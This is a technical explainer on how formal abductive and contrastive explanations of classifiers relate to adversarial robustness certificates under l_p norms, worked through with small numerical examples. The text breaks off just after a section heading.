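# Formal explanations and adversarial robustness: what the absence of adversarial examples guarantees and what it does not

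## What are an adversarial example and a formal explanation?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers in use today, including neural networks, learn their behaviour from training data rather than following a rule written by an engineer. Researchers in two fields still try to prove things about them. Those in adversarial robustness seek a certificate, which is a proof that no small change to a particular input will change its class. Those in formal explainability seek a list of properties of a particular input that guarantee its class, whatever the rest of the input is.

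The two kinds of proof are easy to confuse because both show that no input in some set changes the classifier's prediction, but the sets differ. How much of one guarantee follows from the other depends on the exact definitions and the distance measure.

### Inputs and distances

A feature is one measured property of an input, such as the brightness of a pixel or an applicant's income. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take. The input space, which papers in the field usually call the feature space, contains every combination of these values. A classifier is a function κ that assigns a class to every point of the input space.

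A small classifier makes the definitions easy to check by hand. It has three features, x1, x2 and x3, each a real number between 0 and 1. It assigns an input to class 1 if x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 1, and to class 0 otherwise. The input v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a sum of 1.5, which is 0.5 above the threshold, so it is in class 1. The input w = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) has a sum of 0.9, so it is in class 0.

The three features change by 0, 0.2 and 0.4 between v and w. The distance between the two points depends on the norm, which is the rule for combining those changes into one number.

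| Norm | Other name | Rule | Distance from v to w |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_0 | Hamming | number of features that change | 2 |
| l_1 | Manhattan | sum of the changes | 0.6 |
| l_2 | Euclidean | square root of the sum of squared changes | about 0.447 |
| l_∞ | Chebyshev | largest single change | 0.4 |

For any p ≥ 1, the l_p distance is the p-th root of the sum of the sizes of the changes, each raised to the power p. The l_∞ distance is the limit as p goes to infinity. The l_0 distance, which counts the changes, is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change does not double the count. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) still lists it with the others, as does most of this literature.

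### Adversarial examples

Fix a norm l_p and a distance ε greater than 0. The classifier is robust at v when

∀x in the input space: ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε → κ(x) = κ(v)

The formula means that the classifier κ puts every input x within distance ε of v in the same class as v. These inputs make up the l_p ball around v. An adversarial example is a counterexample to the formula, an x inside the ball with κ(x) ≠ κ(v). *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2025) uses this definition, under which the classifier is robust at v exactly when v has no adversarial example within ε. Global robustness is a much stronger demand, because it requires the same of every point v.

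In the three-feature classifier, w is an adversarial example for v under l_1 with ε = 0.6. The prediction leaves class 1 only when the total falls by more than 0.5. This determines the robustness radius of v, the distance up to which it has no adversarial example. Under l_1 the radius is 0.5. Under l_∞ it is a third of that, about 0.167, because all three features can decrease at once. Under l_2 it is 0.5/√3, about 0.289. Under l_0 it is 1, because setting one feature to 0 still leaves a total of exactly 1, while setting two to 0 leaves 0.5. A robustness certificate therefore has to state its norm, since "robust at v for ε = 0.3" is true under l_1 but false under l_2 and l_∞.

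The term "adversarial example" dates from December 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that changes too small to see could make image classifiers fail. For a given image, the researchers looked for the smallest change, measured in l_2 norm, that would push the image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel value valid. Finding it exactly was too hard, so they used an approximate optimiser, which succeeded on every sample for every network they studied. These tailored changes reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as strong, which made the digits hardly readable, still left it at 51 percent. This is a good reason for the "for every x" in the formula, since testing a few thousand random perturbations without seeing the class change reveals very little about whether an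 adversarial example exists.

Computer security researchers had already studied how to evade classifiers, with attacks on linear classifiers and some close relatives. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, reposted in 2017), extended this work to neural networks and other non-linear models, using malicious PDF files as their main case. Their attacker may alter a file only up to a maximum distance from the original. The choice of distance measure depends on the application. For instance, a spammer can replace only so many words before the message stops making sense, a limit similar to l_0.

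A year after the first paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for using l_∞ on images. A picture with 8 bits per pixel already discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel moves by less than that. They also proposed an explanation for why classifiers sometimes do. In a linear model, each feature can shift slightly in the direction that most favors the wrong class, and the effects add up across features while the l_∞ distance stays the same. The three-feature classifier is a small example of this. With a thousand features and the same 0.5 to spare, a shift of just over 0.0005 in each would change the class. In their best-known demonstration, a shift of 0.007 per pixel changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network.

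These early papers started from correctly classified images and looked for errors. The formula above compares the classifier's output at v only with its outputs near v, not with the correct answer, so a classifier can be robust at a point where it is wrong.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

For an explanation, the distance drops out and a set of features takes its place. Let X be some of the features of v. X is a weak abductive explanation when

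∀x in the input space: (x_i = v_i for every feature i in X) → κ(x) = κ(v)

A set of features X is a weak abductive explanation if every input that agrees with v on the features in X is in the same class as v. The other features may take any values in their domains. The full set of features always meets this condition, but it isn't a very useful explanation. An abductive explanation is a weak one from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. It answers the question "Why this class?" by giving feature values that guarantee the class.

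At v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), if x1 and x2 are fixed, they contribute 1.0, so the total reaches the threshold even if x3 drops to 0. If only x1 is fixed, the other two can both fall to 0, which lowers the total to 0.5 and changes the class. The pair {x1, x2} is therefore an abductive explanation. The three features play identical roles, so {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} are also abductive explanations, and there are no others.

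A contrastive explanation answers "Why not another class?". A set of features Y is a weak contrastive explanation when

∃x in the input space: (x_i = v_i for every feature i outside Y) and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

A set of features Y is a weak contrastive explanation if at least one input agrees with v on every feature outside Y and falls in a different class. It is a contrastive explanation, without the "weak", if no smaller subset of Y meets this condition. At v, freeing x1 alone cannot change the class, because the other two features already add up to 1. Freeing x1 and x2 can, because setting both to 0 lowers the total to 0.5. So each pair of features is also a contrastive explanation. This guarantees only that some values of the free features change the class. Raising x1 and x2 to 1, for example, does not change it.

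In this example the same pairs answer both questions, which is not true in general, but the two kinds of explanation always determine each other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), who formally defined contrastive explanations, proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the abductive explanations of an input are the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. An abductive explanation must hit every contrastive one because, if its fixed features missed one, every feature in that contrastive explanation would be free and the class could change. Here {x1, x2} shares a feature with each of the three pairs, while {x1} alone misses {x2, x3}.

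*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018), which began this line of work, gives a less symmetrical example. Its classifier admits students based on four yes-or-no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam, and good grades. For an applicant with all four, three sets of features each guarantee admission whatever the values of the others: experience and grades; experience, first-time status and the exam; and first-time status, the exam and grades. Each set is minimal because dropping any member loses the guarantee, yet the sets differ in size. "Minimal" in this field normally means that no member can be removed, not that the set is the smallest possible. As for contrast, changing any single feature leaves this applicant admitted, but changing both features in a pair leads to rejection for five of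 the six pairs. The exception is first-time status and the exam, because experience and grades still guarantee admission.

Shih and his co-authors called their sets prime-implicant explanations, after a notion in Boolean logic, and worked with features that take discrete values. The abductive form followed within months in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018; conference version 2019). That paper allowed real-valued features and covered any model that can be written as a set of constraints, provided a solver can decide whether those constraints force the prediction. It included tests on neural networks. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) treats the two views as equivalent and prefers the abductive one because it is more general. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) computes a related kind of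 explanation for medium-sized and large networks.

An explanation also depends on the features' domains. The definition in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives every feature a lower and an upper bound. If all three features in the three-feature classifier could be any real number, setting any one of them to −10 would change the class even with the other two fixed, so the only abductive explanation of v would be the full set of features. Huang and Marques-Silva use such an example, a classifier with three unbounded features where leaving any one of them free can change the prediction.

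The definitions also depend on which inputs "every x" covers. Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish three readings, in which it covers the whole input space, only the inputs that satisfy some stated constraints, or only those that follow a probability distribution, usually one estimated from training data. They work mainly with the unrestricted reading, partly because the most rigorous robustness tools assume it and partly because real inputs drift away from the training data over time. As a result, a combination of values that would never occur in practice can still prevent certification or lengthen an explanation. The explanations defined here are plain ones, which have no limit on distance, while a distance-restricted explanation considers only inputs inside an l_p ball.

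### What other explanation methods prove

The most widely used explanation tools do not prove that any set of features forces the prediction. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, samples inputs, gives more weight to those near v and fits a simple model that approximates the classifier's outputs. SHAP does rest on a theorem, but one about dividing the credit for a prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that only one way of doing this satisfies three axioms. The result presupposes a choice of how to value each group of features, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. If the inputs of the three-feature classifier are uniformly distributed, SHAP gives each feature of v a score of 1/18, which does not show that two features suffice. Anchors, from Ribeiro, Singh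 and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, comes closest. It looks for a rule under which the class stays the same with at least a chosen probability, and establishes this by sampling, to a chosen level of confidence. If x1 is fixed at 0.5 and the other two features are drawn uniformly, the class stays 1 in 87.5 percent of cases. That would pass as an anchor at a threshold of 85 percent, though (0.5, 0, 0) is in class 0. In tests on five datasets, *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) found that between 3.0 and 99.7 percent of the explanations from Anchors, and between 24.0 and 94.1 percent of those from LIME, were "optimistic", meaning that some input matched the explanation but got a different class. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, give the example of an invented bank that approves one loan and refuses another,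 and gives both applicants the same age range and income range as the reason. This cannot happen with an abductive explanation, since any two inputs that match it are in the same class.

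## Does either guarantee imply the other?

The robustness formula and the explanation formula cover different inputs:

| | The classifier is robust at v | X is a weak abductive explanation of v |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | every x with ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε | every x with x_i = v_i for all i in X |
| Features in X | may change a little | keep their values in v |
| Features outside X | may change a little | may take any value in their domains |

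A statement that is true of every input in a set is also true of every input in any subset. An explanation would imply robustness if the inputs that match it included the whole ball, and robustness would imply the explanation if the ball included all the matching inputs. Normally, neither set contains the other. Take v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the three-feature classifier, with the explanation {x1, x2} and an l_∞ ball with ε = 0.1. The input (0.45, 0.5, 0.5) is in the ball but does not match the explanation, because x1 has changed. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0) matches the explanation but is outside the ball, because x3 has changed by 0.5. The two sets share only the inputs where x1 and x2 are exactly 0.5 and x3 is between 0.4 and 0.6.

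The sets do coincide at one extreme. If X is empty, every input matches it, and if ε is 1 and all features lie between 0 and 1, the l_∞ ball contains every input. Either guarantee then means that the classifier assigns the same class to every input. At the other extreme, X contains all the features and only v itself matches. This set always qualifies as an explanation, so every input has one, whether or not it is robust. However, a robust input need not have an explanation that leaves at least one feature free, and an input with such an explanation need not be robust.

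### Four inputs to the three-feature classifier

The margin of an input in class 1 is the amount by which x1 + x2 + x3 exceeds the threshold of 1. The class changes only if the sum falls by more than the margin. Inside the l_∞ ball with ε = 0.1, each feature can fall by 0.1, or to 0 if it starts below 0.1. Under an explanation, the fixed features cannot fall and each free feature can fall to 0. Each guarantee holds if the largest fall it allows in the sum is no more than the margin. There are inputs and explanations for which both guarantees hold, only one holds, or neither holds, and either one can be the one that holds alone.

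| | Explained by x1 alone | Needs all three features |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust at ε = 0.1** | (1, 1, 1), margin 2. In the ball, the sum can fall by 0.3, to 2.7. With only x1 fixed, it can fall by 2, to exactly 1. | (0.45, 0.45, 0.45), margin 0.35. In the ball, the sum can fall by 0.3, to 1.05. With one feature free, it can fall by 0.45, to 0.9. |
| **Not robust at any ε** | (1, 0, 0), margin 0. In the ball, x1 can fall by 0.1, so the sum drops to 0.9. With only x1 fixed, the sum cannot fall, because x2 and x3 are already 0. | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), margin 0. In the ball, the sum can fall by 0.3, to 0.7. With one feature free, it can fall by at least 0.33, to 0.67 or less. |

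Robustness does not imply a short explanation. At the input (0.45, 0.45, 0.45), changing each feature by at most 0.1 never alters the class, but setting any single feature to 0 does, so an explanation must include all three features.

The input (1, 0, 0) shows the reverse case, a correct explanation without robustness. As long as x1 is 1, the other two features can take any value without changing the class. But if they stay at 0, any reduction in x1, such as to 0.999, changes the class to 0. The explanation is still correct because it applies only to inputs where x1 is exactly 1. Those inputs have sums ranging from 1, which is right on the threshold, to 3. Similarly, *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that an abductive explanation guarantees the predicted class for all the inputs it covers, but not the model's confidence in that class.

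Both non-robust examples lie exactly on the threshold, but (1, 0.05, 0), which has a margin of 0.05 and the same explanation, also has adversarial examples at ε = 0.1. By volume, 65.35 percent of this classifier's input space is robust at ε = 0.1 and has an explanation that leaves a feature free, 9.65 percent has such an explanation but is not robust, 6.25 percent is robust but needs all three features, and 18.75 percent has neither property. So the two properties usually go together here, but about one in eight inputs whose explanation leaves a feature free has an adversarial example nearby.

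Most of the robust inputs that need all three features in their explanation are in class 0. If two features of a class 0 input are fixed, the third can still rise to 1, which is enough to reach the threshold by itself. This is true even of (0, 0, 0), the class 0 input farthest from the threshold. Its class cannot change until at least one feature has risen by 1/3, but its explanation still needs all three features, so a larger robustness radius does not imply a shorter explanation.

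Examples from the literature also fill the two mixed cells of the table. Huang and Marques-Silva's classifier with three unbounded features assigns class 1 when x1 is between 0 and 2 and x2 + x3 is at most 4x1. At (1, 1, 1), all three features must be fixed to guarantee the class, but the classifier is robust there under l_∞ up to ε = 1/3. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) gives an example of the opposite case, a tiny neural network with two binary features that outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. At (1, 0), fixing the first feature guarantees the output. Flipping that feature changes the output to 0, so (0, 0) is an adversarial example at l_0 distance 1, the smallest change possible.

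The comparison of falls with margins also works for some real networks. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study networks that add up the outputs of smaller networks, each of which receives only a few features. For each small network, they bound how far its output can push the total towards the other class when some of its features are free. A set of fixed features is sufficient if these bounds add up to no more than the distance between the total and the threshold. When small networks share a feature, the test is stricter than it needs to be, because it lets the shared feature take a different value in each.

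They also measured how many more features an explanation must fix when the other features can vary widely instead of slightly. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, they computed explanations for the 61 patients in the test set, first considering only inputs within 0.1 of each patient under l_∞. The continuous features had been rescaled, so 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. These distance-restricted explanations fixed 29.1 percent of the features on average, or about four. When the free continuous features could range over all the values seen in training, the average rose to 61.2 percent, or about eight, across the 60 cases the method could solve. Since the test is stricter than necessary, the shortest explanations may fix fewer features in both settings.

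### What every adversarial example must change

For every classifier and every norm, an adversarial example for v must change at least one feature in every abductive explanation of v.

To prove this, let X be an abductive explanation of v, and let x be an adversarial example. If x agreed with v on every feature in X, the explanation would guarantee that x is in the same class as v. But x is in a different class, so it must differ from v on at least one feature in X.

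The result also covers weak explanations and any input in another class, however far from x, because the proof uses neither the minimality of X nor the distance between x and v. The result also means that someone who can alter only the features outside X cannot change the class, however large the alterations.

At (1, 0, 0), the only abductive explanation is {x1}, so every adversarial example must change x1. At (0.45, 0.45, 0.45), there are no adversarial examples within 0.1, but the more distant input (0.45, 0.45, 0) is in class 0 and differs only in x3. Every abductive explanation must therefore contain x3 and, by the same reasoning, x1 and x2. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) states as a lemma that if changing a single feature can change the prediction, that feature is in every abductive explanation. The features that an adversarial example changes always form a weak contrastive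 explanation, which connects this result to the hitting-set relationship between abductive and contrastive explanations.

In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved an earlier version that does not start from a particular input. Their explanations are minimal sets of feature values that force a given prediction wherever they occur, and their counterexamples are minimal sets that force a different one. They proved that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample, meaning that the two give different values to at least one feature. One of their examples is a set of rules for predicting whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. One explanation for "yes" is that the restaurant is neither empty nor full and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes. A counterexample is that the restaurant is either empty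 or full and it is not a weekend. The two conflict on the number of customers. To get an adversarial example for a given input, they take the counterexample closest to that input and copy the remaining feature values from the input.

They tried this on neural networks that distinguish handwritten fives from sixes, using images with only black and white pixels. For one image of a five, they allowed 20 chosen pixels to vary and kept the rest fixed. Each of the 20 pixels was an explanation by itself, because if it was black, the network answered "five" whatever the other 19 were. The only counterexample had all 20 pixels white, and the network classified it as a six.

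When explanations don't overlap, as with these 20 pixels, they do imply a form of robustness. If an input has k abductive explanations, no two of which share a feature, an adversarial example must change at least one feature in each. That takes at least k changes, so the classifier is robust at that input under l_0 for ε = k − 1. At (1, 1, 1) in the three-feature classifier, each feature is an explanation by itself, so changing just two features can't alter the class.

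This argument works only for l_0, because l_0 counts the features that change and ignores how much they change. Suppose a different classifier assigns class 1 only when at least one of its three features is exactly 1. At (1, 1, 1) it has the same three explanations, and an adversarial example must again change all three features. But lowering each feature by any amount, however small, changes the class, so under l_∞ the classifier is not robust there for any ε > 0.

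### How much of the input space each guarantee covers

The coverage of an explanation is the set of inputs to which it applies. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) uses coverage to discard redundant explanations when some combinations of feature values are impossible. We can also use coverage to compare an explanation with a ball.

Images of handwritten digits commonly have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The l_∞ ball with ε = 0.1 is a 784-dimensional box with sides at most 0.2 long, since each pixel's brightness can change by up to 0.1 in either direction. The box therefore fills at most 0.2^784, or about 10^−548, of the input space. It is even smaller if some pixels are fully black or white, because those can change in only one direction. The l_2 ball with the same ε fills at most about 10^−1437 of the space.

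Some researchers measure certificates by volume. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reduces inputs to fewer dimensions and certifies a ball there. In the original input space, the certified region extends much further than an ordinary ball because the input can move freely in any direction that the reduction ignores. The region resembles an explanation in those directions and a robustness guarantee in the rest.

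An ordinary explanation that fixes even one real-valued feature covers a region with no volume, just as a flat sheet has no volume in three-dimensional space. The ball, though small, is larger by this measure. But the explanation's region includes inputs much farther from the original, such as images in which every free pixel has changed from black to white, whereas no pixel of an image in the ball differs from the original by more than 0.1.

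The zero also depends on treating brightness as continuous. Digital images normally have 256 brightness levels, so the possible images can be counted. With ε = 0.1, a pixel can move by 25 levels in either direction, which leaves at most 51 possible values, and the ball contains at most 51^784 images. An explanation that fixes k pixels covers 256^(784−k) images, which is more than the ball contains whenever k is at most 228, or 29 percent of the pixels. Such an explanation covers more digital images than the ball even though it has zero volume when brightness is continuous. Both still cover a negligible share of all possible images. For example, an explanation that fixes 100 pixels covers a fraction of about 10^−241.

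When features are real-valued, replacing exact values with ranges gives an explanation some volume in feature space. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, argue that ranges also make explanations more useful, since learning that a patient's height is between 1.75 and 1.84 metres is more informative than learning that it is 1.825 metres. Their method starts from an abductive explanation and widens the range of each fixed feature in turn, as far as possible without changing the prediction.

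One of their examples is a classifier that grades students on four marks from 0 to 10. The final score is the higher of the project mark and a weighted average of the quiz, exam and homework marks. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project. The quiz and project marks are an abductive explanation of the B, because with those two fixed the score is always between 8 and 8.5. The widened version allows any quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and any project mark from 7 to 8.8. The original explanation has zero volume, while the widened one covers 11.9 percent of the input space.

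The result depends on how the ranges grow, because widening one can limit how far another can widen. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the ranges on 12 datasets. The method designed to keep some features from restricting the ranges of others covered up to 72.6 percent more instances, but took 55.65 percent longer.

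A widened explanation can imply robustness, because the ball around the input may fit inside the set of inputs the explanation covers. The student's project mark can rise by 0.8 or fall by 1 without leaving its range, and the quiz mark can move further in both directions. The exam and homework marks can take any value. The classifier is therefore robust at this student's marks under l_∞ for ε = 0.8. At (1, 0, 0) in the three-feature classifier, the explanation cannot be widened, because it fails as soon as x1 drops below 1. The explanation {x1} at (1, 1, 1) cannot be widened either, yet the classifier is robust there, so an explanation that cannot be widened is not evidence of a nearby adversarial example.

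## How are the two related inside an l_p ball?

Every adversarial example changes at least one feature in every abductive explanation, but that rule does not specify how far the feature has to move. Connecting explanations and adversarial examples more closely requires a definition of explanation that includes a distance. The first formal result linking them, from 2019, used a definition without one.

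### Explanations and counterexamples

Ignatiev and colleagues proved that explanations and counterexamples conflict, and that one can work out all the counterexamples of a class from all its explanations, and vice versa. Their restaurant rules have two explanations for the prediction "the customer will wait" and three counterexamples. Each cell of this table gives the feature on which an explanation and a counterexample conflict.

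| | Explanation: neither empty nor full, wait at most 60 minutes | Explanation: weekend, not expensive, wait at most 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Counterexample: empty or full, not a weekend** | number of customers | weekend |
| **Counterexample: wait over 60 minutes** | wait | wait |
| **Counterexample: empty or full, expensive** | number of customers | price |

No cell can be blank. If an explanation and a counterexample agreed on every feature they share, some input would match both, and the classifier would have to put it in two classes. Contradicting one condition in each explanation produces the counterexamples. A wait of over 60 minutes contradicts both explanations. A counterexample that doesn't use the wait has to contradict the first explanation on the number of customers and the second on either the day or the price.

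None of this refers to a particular input. One such input is a weekday customer at an expensive restaurant that is neither empty nor full, with a wait of under ten minutes. The rules predict that this customer will wait. The first and third counterexamples differ from this input only in the number of customers, and the second only in the length of the wait. Changing either feature is therefore enough to change the prediction, and the only abductive explanation fixes both. Ignatiev and his co-authors look for the counterexample closest to an input but set no limit on how close it has to be. Under their definition, every input therefore has an adversarial example unless the classifier gives the same answer everywhere.

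Ignatiev and colleagues kept their experiments small because the lists grow quickly. Besides the handwritten five with 20 variable pixels, they tried a six with seven. Any one of those seven pixels, if white, guaranteed the answer "six", and the only counterexample had all seven black. Twenty black-or-white pixels allow about a million images, whereas a full image of 784 pixels allows about 10^236. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper called the digit example "toyish", another found it compelling, and a third pointed out that the algorithm may need about as many steps as the input space has points.

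Real-valued features make this worse. The theory assumes each feature takes one of a list of values, so a continuous feature must be divided into steps. In the three-feature classifier, which assigns class 1 when x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 1, suppose each feature moves in steps of 0.05. A counterexample to class 1 must then specify all three values, because any feature left open could be 1. There are therefore 1,540 counterexamples, one for each input in class 0. Finding the closest one is the same as finding the closest adversarial example, so the duality saves no work.

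Huang and Marques-Silva give a more general reason why the 2019 result did not carry over to adversarial examples as most researchers define them. An adversarial example depends on a norm and a distance, while a formal explanation depends only on a set of features. They solved this by changing the definition of an explanation.

### Explanations that hold only inside the ball

For a norm l_p and a distance ε, a set of features X is a weak distance-restricted abductive explanation of v when

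∀x in the input space: (‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε and x_i = v_i for every feature i in X) → κ(x) = κ(v)

The condition covers only inputs in the ball that agree with v on X. As before, we drop the word "weak" when removing any one feature from X would break the guarantee. Similarly, Y is a weak distance-restricted contrastive explanation when some input in the ball agrees with v on every feature outside Y and has a different class.

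This guarantee is weaker than both of the earlier ones. If the classifier is robust at v, every set of features meets the condition, because the condition covers only inputs in the ball. If X is a plain explanation, it meets the condition at every ε, because the condition covers only inputs that match v on X. Neither converse holds. At (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) under l_∞ with ε = 0.2, fixing x1 and x2 guarantees class 1 inside the ball, since x3 can fall only to 0.25 and the sum only to 1.15. But the classifier is not robust there, and {x1, x2} is not a plain explanation.

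*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) had already used nearly the same definition for image classifiers. The idea of limiting the changes came from earlier work on text classifiers, which allowed each word to change either within an ε-ball or to one of its k closest tokens. *VERIX* measures the distance over the free features only, which gives the same number because the fixed features do not change. It also lets the output vary by up to a chosen amount δ, so that the definition works for models that predict a number. For classifiers, δ is 0.

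Papers use different names for a set of features that meets the condition inside an l_p ball. Wu and her co-authors call it an "optimal robust explanation", although their "optimal" means only that no feature can be removed. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and Refaeli and colleagues use "sufficient explanation". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses "distance-restricted or robust explanations", and Boumazouza and colleagues mostly use "abductive explanations". To know whether an explanation holds for all values of the free features, a reader has to check whether ε appears in its definition.

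### Robust means that the explanation is empty

For a given norm and ε, the classifier is robust at v if and only if the empty set is the only distance-restricted abductive explanation of v.

If X is empty, the requirement to agree with v on X disappears, leaving the robustness formula. So the empty set is a weak explanation exactly when the classifier is robust at v. In that case, no other weak explanation is minimal, because removing all its features still leaves a weak explanation.

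Wu and colleagues treat this case as a sign that ε is too small, because an empty set explains nothing. For someone who wants a certificate, it is the best possible result. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, add that such an input has no distance-restricted contrastive explanation either, because every point in the ball has the same class.

It follows that, for the same norm and ε, an input can have a certificate or an explanation that names features, but not both. An explanation that names four pixels proves that at least four adversarial examples exist within ε. Each pixel is named because freeing it, along with the pixels that were already free, would allow the class to change. The input that shows this must change that pixel and leave the other three alone, so the four inputs are all different. Wu and her co-authors present these inputs as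 counterfactuals, examples of how the prediction could have been different.

The input (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) shows the transition. Its sum is 1.35, so the class changes when the sum falls by more than 0.35. Under l_∞, each free feature can fall by ε, up to its full value of 0.45.

| ε under l_∞ | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.35/3, about 0.1167 | the empty set | none |
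| above that, up to 0.175 | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} | {x1, x2, x3} |
| above 0.175, up to 0.35 | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} |
| above 0.35 | {x1, x2, x3} | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} |

With all three features free, the sum can fall by 3ε, which is at most 0.35 when ε is at most 0.35/3. This first threshold is the robustness radius. With one feature fixed, the sum can fall by 2ε, and with two fixed, by ε, so the other two thresholds are 0.35/2 and 0.35. At ε = 0.2, {x1, x2} is an explanation, but (0.25, 0.45, 0.25) and (0.45, 0.25, 0.25) are adversarial examples. Each has a sum of 0.95 and changes x3 and only one of the two fixed features.

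### Hitting sets inside the ball

In every row of the table, the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that this duality, already known for plain explanations, also holds inside any l_p ball.

The proof uses the fact that a set of features X is not a weak abductive explanation exactly when some input in the ball agrees with v on X and has another class. This is also the condition for the features outside X to be a weak contrastive explanation. So for any X, either X is a weak abductive explanation or the remaining features are a weak contrastive one, but not both.

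As with plain explanations, a weak abductive explanation must hit every contrastive explanation, or the class could still change. Conversely, suppose X hits every contrastive explanation but is not a weak abductive explanation. Then the features outside X form a weak contrastive explanation. Removing features from it one at a time, as long as the class can still change, leaves a contrastive explanation that X misses, which contradicts the assumption. The weak abductive explanations are therefore exactly the sets that hit every contrastive explanation, and the minimal ones are the abductive explanations. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones.

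The first row of the table fits too. When there are no contrastive explanations, the empty set trivially hits all of them. Conversely, no set can share a feature with the empty set, so nothing hits it and there are no contrastive explanations.

The proof works for any region of the input space, not just an l_p ball, provided that both kinds of explanation use the same region. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Distance-Restricted Explanations* that earlier work on explanations under constraints found similar properties, including this duality.

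A related proposition has two parts, of which only the first is true. The first is that the features an adversarial example changes form a weak contrastive explanation. The second, which appears in the 2023 paper and both 2024 follow-ups, is that if the features in which some input x differs from v form a weak contrastive explanation, there is an adversarial example no farther from v than x is. A counterexample is v = (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) and x = (0.44, 0.45, 0.45), with ε = 0.4 under l_∞. Only feature x1 differs, and {x1} is a contrastive explanation because x1 can fall to 0.05, but no input within 0.01 of v is in class 0. The second part should guarantee only an adversarial example within ε of v. With that correction, Y is a weak contrastive explanation inside the ball exactly when the ball contains an adversarial example that changes only features in Y. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024)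 state nearly this version in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, though it holds only if both sides of the equivalence use the same ball.

### Plain explanations as a special case

Plain explanations are distance-restricted explanations under l_0 with ε equal to the number of features. An input can differ from v in at most that many features, so the ball of radius ε around v contains the whole input space.

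If every feature has a bounded range, a large enough ball in any other norm also covers the whole feature space. If features are unbounded, only l_0 has a ball of finite radius that covers it. A smaller ball can be enough to give the plain explanation. In the table, the explanation at (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) is the plain one for any ε above 0.35.

Huang and Marques-Silva give a classifier with three unbounded features that assigns class 1 when x1 is strictly between 0 and 2 and x2 + x3 is at most 4x1. The only plain explanation of (1, 1, 1) is the full set of features, but under l_1 with ε = 1, they find that {x1} is enough. Up to ε = 0.5 the explanation is empty, because x1 has to fall below 0.5 before 4x1 drops below 2, and using part of the distance to raise x2 or x3 instead is less effective. For ε above 0.5 and up to 2, the explanation is {x1}. Beyond 2, x2 or x3 alone can rise above 3 and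 change the class, so all three features are necessary. Only the restricted explanation shows that x1 matters more than the other features near this input, since the plain one includes all three.

Under l_0, the robustness radius is one less than the size of the smallest plain contrastive explanation, because that size is the smallest number of features that must change to change the class. If an input in another class differs from v in a set of features D, then D is a weak contrastive explanation and contains a contrastive explanation. Conversely, for every contrastive explanation, there is an input in another class that differs from v only in those features.

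At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the smallest contrastive explanations are pairs, which gives a radius of 1. By duality, the size of the smallest contrastive explanation is also the size of the smallest set that hits every abductive explanation, so finding that set gives the exact radius. Counting abductive explanations that do not overlap gives only a lower bound. At this input, the three abductive explanations are also pairs and any two of them overlap, so the method can count only one and the bound is 0.

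Inside a ball with another norm, the smallest contrastive explanation is the smallest set of features that an attacker has to change to flip the prediction without moving farther than ε. At (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) under l_∞, an attacker has to change three features at ε = 0.15, two at ε = 0.2 and one at ε = 0.4. Izza and Marques-Silva developed a method to search for these sets. Each set proves that the classifier is not robust at the input.

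### The norm decides how free features share the distance

The same ε can give very different explanations under different norms. At (0.45, 0.45, 0.45), the largest possible fall in the sum depends on the norm and on the number of free features:

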